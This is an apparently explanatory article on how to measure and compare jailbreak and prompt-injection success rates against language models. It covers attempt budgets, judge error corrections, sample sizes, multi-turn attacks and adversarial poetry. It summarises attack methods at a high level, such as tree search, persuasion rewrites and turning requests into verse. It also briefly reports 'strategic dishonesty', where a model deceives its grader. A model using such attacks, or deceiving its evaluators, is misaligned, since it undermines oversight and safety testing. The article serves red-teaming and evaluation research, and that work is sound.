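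Correcting for this is hard in a small study, because the testers must estimate *r* in the formula from the same few templates. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions and found that a standard correction still gave intervals that missed the true rate too often. Only a Bayesian model that allowed each cluster its own success rate gave intervals that contained the true rate about as often as intended at every sample size. Testers who don't fit such a model can at least report the results for each template, so readers can see whether a few templates produced all the successes.

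### Several tries per request

An attempt budget has the opposite effect on the count because it combines many tries into one result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that a 1% chance of success per try becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success after 90 independent tries, and a 98% chance after 392.

Huang and colleagues proposed a jailbreaking method that samples eight replies at each of 49 model settings, or 392 replies per request, and counts the attack as successful if the most promising reply is harmful. They reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for an older method called GCG. But as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, GCG had only one reply per request. It had generated 500 candidate prompts along the way, and a fairer comparison would have let it try 392 of them. The gap may reflect a better method, more attempts or both.

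Some studies, such as *The Great Pretender* (2026), count a request as broken only if all *k* repeated attempts succeed, rather than if any one does, so their rates fall as *k* grows. A jailbreak that works 90% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, but would succeed in all ten only 35% of the time. The stricter count suits an attacker who needs the jailbreak to work reliably, for instance to get through a long project without a refusal. If the attacker needs only one answer and can easily retry, the looser count is more suitable, but it gives a judge who sometimes mistakes harmless replies for harmful ones more chances to err.

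### When some requests are harder than others

The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* requires the same *p* for every request. Suppose instead that half the requests in a test have a 2% chance of success per try and the other half have none. The average is still 1%, but the success rate after 392 tries is 50%, because the other half never succeed. When requests differ in difficulty, using the average *p* in the formula always overstates the success rate after repeated independent tries.

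Chouldechova and colleagues sampled replies from two Llama 2 models at 49 settings, with 49 replies per prompt at each setting. The average success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, because the added randomness gave many prompts a small chance of success where they had almost none before. Two systems can therefore have the same single-try success rate but differ greatly in how well they resist an attacker who keeps trying.

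Figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show how inaccurate the formula can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt on every target had the same 4.7% chance of success, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The figure for ten attempts is close, but the one for 100 is far too high, presumably because attacks succeed early on the easy targets and leave only the hard ones.

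These figures measure attacks on agents that use tools, so 63% is not the chance that a chatbot user with 100 tries will get a prohibited answer. Anthropic's system card charts two versions of the benchmark, both of which target such agents. One covers only indirect prompt injection, in which the malicious instructions are in outside data, and the other adds direct injection and jailbreaks. The Decoder describes the attacks as "very strong" prompt injections, which would fit either chart.

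The kind of attack is clearer in the card's coding test, which used only indirect prompt injection. An automated attacker called Shade succeeded against Opus 4.5 in its standard mode 0.7% of the time with one attempt and 17.5% of the time with 200. If the attempts were independent, the rate with 200 would be about 75%. The actual rate was far lower, even though Shade adapts to its failures.

Newer models show the same pattern at lower rates. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's figures for attack success rates, which are 0.5% for one attempt and 5.5% within 15 for Opus 4.8, and 0.2% and 2.0% for Opus 5. If attempts were independent, the rates within 15 would be about 7% and 3%. The 63% for Opus 4.5 came from a different benchmark and attempt budget, so comparing it with 2.0% would greatly exaggerate the progress between the models.

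In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model how requests differ in difficulty. They assume that the success chances of individual requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from a limited number of attempts on each request. Under this assumption, when the number of attempts *N* is large, the share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−α), where a small α means that many requests are very hard. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract, or 1.25 according to their introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

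A rough version of their method can be applied to the Opus 4.5 figures. Between 10 and 100 attempts, the share of targets that remained unbroken fell from 66.4% to 37%. If another tenfold increase shrank it by the same factor, 1,000 attempts would succeed against about 79% of targets. This extrapolates from only two points, but it is more plausible than the near-certain success that the independence formula predicts.

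Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly changes the text of a request did worse than a rival method, ADV-LLM, after one attempt but better after 15. Researchers who report results for only one number of attempts could therefore recommend defending against the wrong attack.

A study can also make many attempts on only a few targets. In a test of Opus 4.5 operating a computer, Anthropic gave the attacker, Shade, up to 200 attempts per scenario, and no attack succeeded when the model used extended thinking. Every 200-attempt rate in the system card's table is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were only 14 scenarios. If so, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends up to 23%, even though Shade may have made thousands of attempts.

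The successor model's figures are also consistent with 14 scenarios. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which would be 11 and 8 of the 14. If the safeguards had no effect and the two runs differed in just three scenarios, there would be a one in four chance that all three differences favored the same run. The safeguards may well help, but this test is weak evidence that they do.

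### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A provider may want to know about failures that happen once in 100,000 requests, but a small test almost certainly won't contain one. Counting successful attacks doesn't help, because the count is zero whether such failures are rare or absent. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by estimating the probability that it will draw a harmful reply, even if the reply they observe is harmless.

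The researchers chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a version of Claude trained without refusals wrote 100,000 queries asking how to make it. The researchers measured each query's probability of drawing a specific harmful answer from a target model. They then took a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries and extrapolated from its ten highest probabilities to estimate the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of record-breaking events such as floods. If *p* is the highest probability among *n* queries, the theory suggests that −log(−log *p*) should rise roughly in a straight line with log *n*.

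The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they can falsely reassure a developer. The average error across the main tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A developer can treat a high forecast as a warning that a rare failure is likely, but can't rely on a low one to rule it out.

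In a smaller and more realistic trial, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or more replies to each query and checked them for words that a useful answer would contain. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would draw such an answer more than half the time. This is closer to what an outside tester could do, since it needs no access to the model's internal probabilities, but it takes far more replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of replies needed by using importance sampling. The method steers the model toward the harmful behaviour so that rare replies become common, then corrects the estimate for the steering.

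Both the forecasts and the rule of three assume that future queries will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not adapt, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. A forecast based on 1,000 failed jailbreaks of known kinds can estimate the results of 100,000 more of the same kinds, but not the results of a new technique.

### How many requests a comparison needs

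To compare two systems, a tester needs enough requests to distinguish a real difference from luck. A standard approximation for the number of independent requests per system is

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Comparing one system with a fixed standard, such as a promise that no more than 5% of attacks will succeed, takes fewer requests because only one of the two rates is uncertain.

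| Rates to tell apart | Requests for one system against a fixed standard | Requests for each of two systems |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | about 36 | about 80 |
| 5% and 10% | about 185 | about 430 |
| 1% and 2% | about 980 | about 2,300 |

In each row one rate is double the other, but the required number of trials grows quickly as the rates fall, because a rare event has to happen several times before anyone can estimate its rate. If the requests share templates and the design effect is 5.5, distinguishing 5% from 10% takes about 2,400 trials per system, and distinguishing 1% from 2% takes almost 13,000. Running both systems on the same requests can reduce these numbers if the requests that defeat one system tend to defeat the other.

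Allowing more tries per request can also reduce the number of requests needed. If every request has the same chance of success on each try, rates of 1% and 2% become about 39% and 64% after 50 independent tries, and roughly 65 requests per system are enough to tell those apart. The tester writes fewer requests but still has to collect more than 3,000 replies from each system. If the requests are not about equally hard, the gap after 50 tries may be much smaller, or the system that did better on the first try may do worse after 50.

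## Grading the outputs and comparing models

These sample sizes hold only if the judge grades every reply correctly. If the judge errs consistently in one direction, testing more prompts only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Comparing two models is harder still because the judge may err differently on each, and their attack success rates may measure different things.

### How judges go wrong

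Some replies open with eager agreement but give an attacker nothing useful. In 2024 Souly and colleagues published a benchmark aimed at this problem, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the studies that exposed the brittleness of rule-based judges, which search a reply for fixed words or patterns, such as stock phrases of refusal. These judges can mistake an empty agreement, or a refusal in unfamiliar words, for a successful attack.

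Other replies refuse and then give the requested content anyway. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) describes a reply that declined to help with emotional abuse and then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". In a small manual sample, about a fifth of the confirmed successes opened with a refusal or with defensive or educational language. A judge who read only the first lines would have misjudged these. Franco counts them all as jailbreaks, which is fair when the reply sets out a complete fraud step by step, but more doubtful for the list of tactics, since advice for victims of abuse often includes such a list.

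A reply can also comply fully and still be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a case in which Llama 3, asked for persuasive scripts for a political campaign, produced a template with blanks for the candidate's name, office and district. Models may even give useless replies deliberately. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites research on "strategic dishonesty", in which a model fools the judge with a deceptive answer that sounds harmful.

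Sometimes the problem is the request itself, as with Chu and colleagues' prompts about political activities. Their set also includes prompts that ask for tips on using adult dating apps or how adult websites charge subscribers. Without any jailbreak, some models answered 80% to 94% of the prompts in certain categories, including adult content. The judge may have recorded compliance correctly every time, but answering such questions doesn't violate a provider's policy under any reasonable reading.

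Testers therefore need a written rule for what counts as a success before they can assess a judge's accuracy. The rule must also be sensible, because a criterion can be perfectly precise and still irrelevant. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example "the reply contains the word hibiscus".

Even with a rule, people find partial compliance hard to classify. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 240 replies as safe, harmful or ambiguous. After settling their disagreements, they still left 108 (45%) as ambiguous. That share is much higher than is typical because they had chosen many replies on which automatic judges disagreed. On the 132 replies labelled safe or harmful, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, matched it 102 times.

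### Correcting for judge error

Anyone who estimates how common a disease is from an imperfect test faces the same problem, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. The correction needs two facts about the judge. Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it passes. If the true success rate is *θ*, the judge will on average flag a share

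*p* = sensitivity × *θ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *θ*).

The first term is the real successes that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction by solving for *θ*:

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity reports a success rate of 12%. The corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.85, or about 2.4%. In a test of 1,000 replies, roughly 24 would be harmful, and the judge would flag 22 of them along with 98 of the 976 harmless ones. Although the judge seems accurate, about four in five reported jailbreaks would be false positives.

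False alarms inflate the reported rate this much because most of a robust model's replies are harmless. With 90% specificity, the reported rate will be about 10% even for a model that never fails. The same judge distorts the rate little when most attacks succeed, and a true rate of 80% would be reported as 78%. Judge error is therefore a major concern when testing a model that resists nearly every attack, but it matters little in Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1.

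The corrected figure is only as reliable as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from replies people have labelled. If the judge passed 90 of 100 harmless replies, the Wilson interval for its specificity runs from 83% to 94%. At 94% the corrected rate in the example would be almost 7%, and at 88% it would be zero. Below 88% it would be negative, because false alarms alone would exceed the 12% observed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If sensitivity is 60% and specificity is 50%, the denominator is 0.1, and a sampling error of 2 percentage points in the reported rate becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected rate.

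Retries make false alarms more common. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, and the attacker has 100 tries per request. The judge will count about 63% of requests as broken even if the model refuses every time. Applying the formula to that 63% with the 1% error rate for single replies gives a meaningless result.

Small studies have an advantage in grading because testers with, say, 20 apparent successes can read them all in full and throw out the false alarms, which is more reliable than a formula. They should also read a random sample of the apparent failures to look for successes the judge missed.

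### What audits of automated judges have found

Judges can differ widely on the same replies. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested a dedicated safety classifier and three general chat models on 596 replies that people had already labelled. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of the replies it flagged were harmless. The chat models were right 81% to 94% of the time when they flagged a reply, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. For every 100 harmful replies, the classifier would count about 117 successful attacks and the least sensitive chat model 6 or 7, so a developer could make a model look far safer by choosing that chat model as the judge.

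Gao then attacked the judges to make them change their verdicts. Two annotators checked 80 of the replies whose verdicts had been reversed and found the harmful content still present in all of them. A new jailbreak that produces odd or disguised text may therefore affect the judge as well as the target. *A Coin Flip for Safety* argues that judges get worse when they grade replies to jailbreaks or replies from unfamiliar models, and that it is therefore unclear across the field whether newer attacks succeed more often or merely exploit judges better.

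Erez and colleagues at Fujitsu studied the judges inside Garak, a popular open-source program that sends stored attacks to a model and counts the successes. Most of Garak's built-in judges (82%) use fixed rules. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack against three models and collected about 23,000 replies. They graded each reply with both Garak's own judge and Grok 4.1, a general-purpose model. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six categories. In one category they disagreed on 97%.

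To estimate which judge was right, the researchers used GPT-5.2 as a referee. In the 22 unstable categories, Grok agreed with the referee 89% of the time and Garak's judges 72%. For malware generation, the figures were 95% and 21%. Replacing a few of the worst judges raised overall agreement to about 82% and added only 15 cents to the cost of a scan. But Garak's rules did better than Grok in four categories, and a majority vote of three models did slightly worse than Grok alone.

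These accuracy figures measure agreement with another language model, GPT-5.2, which may share Grok's mistakes. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 counted a success that the researcher rejected. The 93% agreement is reasonable support for using GPT-5.2 as the referee, though a second annotator from outside the team would have made it stronger.

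Erez and colleagues also report that a scanner's success rate can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. They calculate this margin from the share of replies on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagree, as if every disagreement shifted the success rate in the same direction. Some disagreements would cancel out, so 33 points is a worst case.

### When two success rates can be compared

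Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. In a medical trial, nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part. Huang and colleagues' comparison of 392 replies per request with a single reply has the same flaw.

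Two well-known studies both report a "Top-1" success rate but define it differently. One counts a request as broken if any of the available jailbreaks works on it. The other reports the success rate of the single best jailbreak across all requests. If ten jailbreaks each worked on a different tenth of the requests, the first rate would be 100% and the second 10%.

Comparisons with a baseline are often unfair because the jailbreak gets more tries. Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries per request but gave the plain requests only one. For Llama 2 7B Chat, their best jailbreak scored 88% and most of the others scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues gave plain requests 50 tries too, and the score reached 83%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but the result suggests that most of the 17 jailbreaks did no better than repeating the plain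 request.

Comparing risk categories within one model has a similar problem. If a model fails on more adult-content prompts than hate-speech prompts, it may be weaker on adult content, or the adult-content prompts may have been harder. The comparison makes sense if both sets of prompts come from real use, because the rates then describe how often each failure occurs in practice.

The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate must accurately measure the quantity it stands for. Using the same judge on both models doesn't guarantee this. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This would happen if the judge flagged 76% of harmful replies and 16% of harmless ones from the first system, and 90% and 30% from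 the second.

A larger sample makes this error more convincing. With 50 replies per system, the judge would count about 23 successes for one and 30 for the other, and a careful tester would attribute the gap to chance. With 15,000 replies per system, the gap would exceed 20 standard errors, and the tester would confidently report a difference that doesn't exist.

Judges make more mistakes on some models than on others. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also found that a rule-based judge gave their jailbreak a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the ranking of the two models. Judges may also favour replies from their own model family, and their errors may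 depend on reply length.

To correct for this, testers need the judge's error rates for each model separately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that testers can reuse one set of human labels across models only if the judge errs equally on all of them. Because that assumption is in doubt here, it is safer to have people label some replies from every model, ideally without knowing which model wrote them.

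A comparison has to measure the same quantity in each case, and sometimes that requires different procedures. For example, a company that wants to compare toxic speech in English and French needs one definition of toxicity but different prompts, and perhaps different judges, for the two languages.

### One prompt or a whole conversation

Changing the threat model changes the quantity, as Cisco's tests of 15 proprietary models show. For Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco used 2,006 single prompts per model, plus a total of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 longer conversations, in which the attacker could react to each reply. These are some of the attack success rates:

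| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

On single prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look equally robust. In conversations, attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on Claude Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did about as badly as Grok without reasoning on single prompts, but had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models in conversations. The data would therefore support different choices for a buyer who expects attackers to persist through a conversation and one who expects people to paste in a prompt they found online.

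Cisco's figures can't show that conversation makes some models weaker and others stronger, because its single-prompt and conversation tests must have differed in something besides length. An attacker who can hold a conversation can also send one prompt and stop, so with the same requests and attacks, attacks should succeed on at least as many requests in the conversation test. Yet all three Nova models did better in conversations, by 26 to 35 percentage points.

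Conley and Chang count prompts in one test and attacks in the other, with about 4.8 attacks per conversation. A conversation that succeeds only at its fifth attack may count as one success and four failures, even though the attacker got what he wanted. They also don't report using the same harmful requests in both tests. The gap between a model's two results therefore mixes the effect of conversation with differences in requests and counting. Their rule that any gap above 15 points should trigger a manual review is harmless as a reason to look closer, but the threshold has no clear meaning.

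The intervals in the report are probably also too narrow, because the formula ignores that each model's attacks are clustered in about 97 conversations. Correcting this would hardly affect the gap between 88% and 8%, but it could affect comparisons among the eight models whose rates in conversations lie between 7.89% and 16.20%.

The comparison between the two Grok settings is much cleaner. Cisco used the same model, prompts and procedure, changing only whether the model reasoned before answering, and the success rate in conversations fell from 88% to 43%. Reasoning may also change the style of a reply, which could affect the judge's labels. Conley and Chang took those labels from an earlier stage of Cisco's work without rechecking them and give no error rates. But the judge would have to label replies very inconsistently to produce a 45-point gap.

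Cisco draws a broader conclusion in its blog post on the results, calling vulnerability to multi-turn attacks "a structural property of the current frontier". Every tested model failed on some of these attacks, but that doesn't establish a common structural cause. The range across models, from 8% to 88%, suggests that developers can do a great deal about the problem. As in its post on R1, Cisco recommends the kind of protections it sells.

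### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Franco's study for AI4I is far larger than most red-team studies, and its grading is more careful. Franco tested three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1) with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, using two kinds of attack on each model. In a tree search, an attacking model writes several versions of a request, a scorer rates the replies, and the attacker develops the most promising versions further. In a persuasion attack, the attacking model rewrites the request once, using a technique such as an appeal to authority, and gets no feedback.

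During the attacks, a fast scorer flagged possible successes. Five judges from five companies then graded every flagged reply, and Franco counted a reply as a jailbreak if at least four judges called it harmful. For one kind of attack on Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the replies the scorer had flagged.

The two attacks combined succeeded in 5.76% of attempts against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. Each rate is based on 15,652 attempts, so its 95% confidence interval extends less than half a percentage point either way. If sampling error were the only concern, these rates would be enough to rank the models, with Fable 5.1, the newest, as the worst.

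The combined rates are harder to interpret than they look. They count a tree-search attempt, which can involve many prompts, the same as a persuasion attempt, which uses one. The 8.19% for Fable 5.1 is the average of 8.75% for tree search and 7.63% for persuasion, so it isn't the success rate of any particular attacker. An attacker who could use both methods would succeed on between 8.75% and 16.4% of the requests, depending on how often both methods work on the same ones.

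The average also depends on the mix of requests, which here includes medical, legal and financial advice as well as cybersecurity. On the cybersecurity requests, attacks succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1, so an official worried about hacking would rank Fable 5.1 well above Opus 4.8.

Franco kept every judge's verdict and could therefore test how the ranking depends on the four-vote rule:

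| Judges who must call the reply harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every voting rule. The order of the other two models depends on how many of the five judges must agree. Opus 4.8 has a slightly higher rate than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes are enough, but Fable 5.1 has three times the rate of Opus 4.8 when all five must agree. Franco acknowledges this reversal and advises stating the voting rule whenever the comparison is quoted.

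In the study's table, moving from four votes to five cuts the rate by a factor of 4.2 for Opus 4.8, 3.3 for Fable 5 and 2.0 for Fable 5.1, which contradicts Franco's claim that every model's rate falls by a similar factor. The strictest judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated only 20% of flagged replies harmful, against 58% to 67% for the other four, and a unanimous verdict requires its vote. Fable 5.1's rate therefore falls least either because its harmful replies are more blatant or because Gemini judges their style differently. Franco takes the widening gap between the Fable models as a sign of real harm and argues that a fixed panel leaves the gaps between models intact. Both arguments depend on the panel erring equally on all three models, which nobody has checked by hand on a large sample.

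### Counting only the answered prompts

The models also differed in how often they returned empty replies. An empty reply can't be harmful, so Franco calculated success rates only for the answered attempts.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts answered, both attacks | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, answered attempts | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
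| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

For tree search, the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 almost disappears, and the gap between the two Fable models shrinks from 3.7 percentage points to 2.3. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes largely from answering less often. For persuasion, the differences remain large.

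The rate for answered prompts is informative, but it measures something different from the overall rate and doesn't correct it. A model that refused 99 requests out of 100 and answered the last one harmfully would score 100% on it. Safeguards are meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, so the overall rate is the right one for estimating how often attackers will succeed. The rate for answered prompts is more useful for predicting what might happen if the developer made the model less likely to refuse. Franco would have had to include harmless requests to find out whether Fable 5 refuses too much.

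Each model also answered a different set of prompts. Fable 5 presumably answered the ones that looked most innocent, while Opus 4.8 answered nearly all the prompts. Franco describes the persuasion result as a difference among prompts that all three models answered, but the table uses each model's own set. Comparing the models only on the prompts that all three answered would have been fairer.

### A changed attacker

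The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 has a more serious problem, because the two models faced different attackers. Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the same round, using Qwen3-32B as the attacking model. The tests of Fable 5.1 came some months later and used a newer attacker, Qwen3.8-27B. The scorer that guided the tree search also changed. If attacks succeeded more often against Fable 5.1, the reason could be a weaker model or a better attacker.

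Franco discloses the change and offers three reasons to think it doesn't explain everything. The first is that a better attacker should help about equally with every kind of attack, but the reported gap between the Fable models is 16-fold for persuasion and "exactly zero" for tree search among answered prompts. These figures don't match the study's own tables, where the persuasion gap is 18-fold overall and about 14-fold among answered prompts. The tree-search rates are 9.74% and 12.07%, a difference of about 3.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance.

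The premise is also doubtful, because a better writer could easily help more with persuasion than with tree search. Persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes a single message, while tree search lets a clumsy attacker try again. Even if tree search had shown no gap, the attacker could still have been the cause.

Franco's second reason is that a stronger attacker shouldn't make a model look safer, yet success on child-safety requests under tree search "more than halved". That is an exaggeration, since successes fell by 46%, from 76 to 41. The point still holds, because the new attacker is unlikely to have caused this fall, and Fable 5.1 probably did improve there. But an improvement in one category doesn't show how much the attacker contributed to the increases elsewhere.

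The third reason is that the attackers are similar in size and come from the same family. Size doesn't predict skill well across model generations. Franco explains elsewhere that the change of attacker was necessary because the old one was no longer the strongest available.

Franco concludes that the direction of the difference is defensible but its size is not. The direction seems likely to be right for persuasion, because an 18-fold increase is a lot to attribute to a new attacker. For tree search, even the direction is uncertain. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is more reliable, since both faced the same attacker in the same round. None of these rates describes Anthropic's full service, because the study did not model production safeguards such as output filters.

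Franco notes that rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the matter. The rerun could be small. If the true persuasion rates are close to 0.4% and 7.6%, about 115 randomly chosen requests per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided both models faced the same attacker and judges. Detecting the smaller tree-search gap would take about 720 requests per model. Either test would be better evidence of whether Fable 5.1 is weaker than Fable 5 than the existing 15,652 attempts per model.

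## Testing whether a bypass is broad

Someone who calls a weakness systematic is claiming that one technique keeps working when other things change. Testers can check this by reusing the technique while changing the request, the kind of harm, the tester, the model version and the safeguards. A high success rate doesn't show that a single flaw is responsible. Cisco's 50 successes against DeepSeek R1, for example, may have relied on 50 different tricks.

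The easiest check is to run the finished jailbreak on requests that weren't used to develop it. The next is to try requests from other fields, because a classifier may cover only one field. Then somebody else should try the technique from a written description, because the first tester may have made small choices, such as rewording a request that didn't fit, without noticing that the technique depended on them.

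A jailbreak that also works on the next version of the model suggests that the developer's usual training doesn't remove the flaw. If a patch stops the original jailbreak but not a reworded one, the developer has blocked one wording without fixing the weakness.

### What testers mean by "universal"

Testers usually call a jailbreak universal if it works on many requests, but they disagree about how many and which. Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, uses the term for jailbreaks that let someone carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model, not for ones that just get it to say one toxic thing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines universal jailbreaks as ones that work on many different prohibited requests without a redesign for each. OpenAI asked the outside red teams it hired for prohibited replies on "multiple examples", then tried the attacks that met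 this standard on long hacking tasks.

OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak at every turn will make slow progress, while one with a universal jailbreak can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI security nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the most precise definition of a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak must succeed on at least 75% of 72 requests in one field, such as explosives. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more loosely, for a style of writing that works on many models, although each request needs its own poem. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI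 Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge safeguards or compare them across models. The differing uses of "universal" are a good example of this problem.

The number of universal jailbreaks a study finds can depend heavily on how it defines "universal". FAR.AI found 448 for Grok 4.5, each of which worked in at least one of five fields. None reached 75% in biology, so the count would have been zero if the definition had required success in all five fields. If it had required only a few successes, as OpenAI's first test for outside red teams did, the count would probably have been well above 448.

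### Adversarial poetry

Bisconti and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as 20 poems in English and Italian, each ending with an instruction. The poems covered cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of human control over AI. They sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine companies. Three language models judged the replies by majority vote, and people checked a sample. The judges counted 62% of the replies as unsafe.

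Twenty poems are a narrow basis for a claim about all language models, and these 20 may not be typical. The study labels them the "Top 20" in a table, which suggests that the researchers picked them from a larger set. The study also gives no success rate for the same 20 requests written in prose.

The researchers therefore ran a second, larger test. They took 1,200 harmful requests in 12 categories from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, and had DeepSeek R1 turn each one into verse. R1 followed fixed instructions and used five of the hand-written poems as examples of style. Each model received both the prose and the verse versions. These are the attack success rates (ASRs) for one or two models from each company:

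| Model | 20 hand-written poems | Requests in prose | Same requests in verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 10.15% | 66.73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% | 8.81% | 76.71% |
| Magistral Medium | 95% | 22.92% | 77.19% |
| Qwen3-Max | 90% | 2.93% | 55.44% |
| Kimi K2 | 75% | 6.80% | 64.72% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 5.14% | 43.44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 2.06% | 9.69% |
| Grok 4 | 35% | 16.04% | 34.40% |
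| GPT-5 | 10% | 1.10% | 6.14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 2.27% | 0.60% |
| All 25 models | 62% | 8.08% | 43.07% |

The larger test is good evidence that the technique works on new requests. R1 applied one fixed procedure to requests that nobody had chosen to suit it, and the average success rate rose fivefold. The test is also good evidence that the technique works across many kinds of harm, since the rate rose in all 12 categories, with increases ranging from 25 percentage points for sexual content to 45 for privacy.

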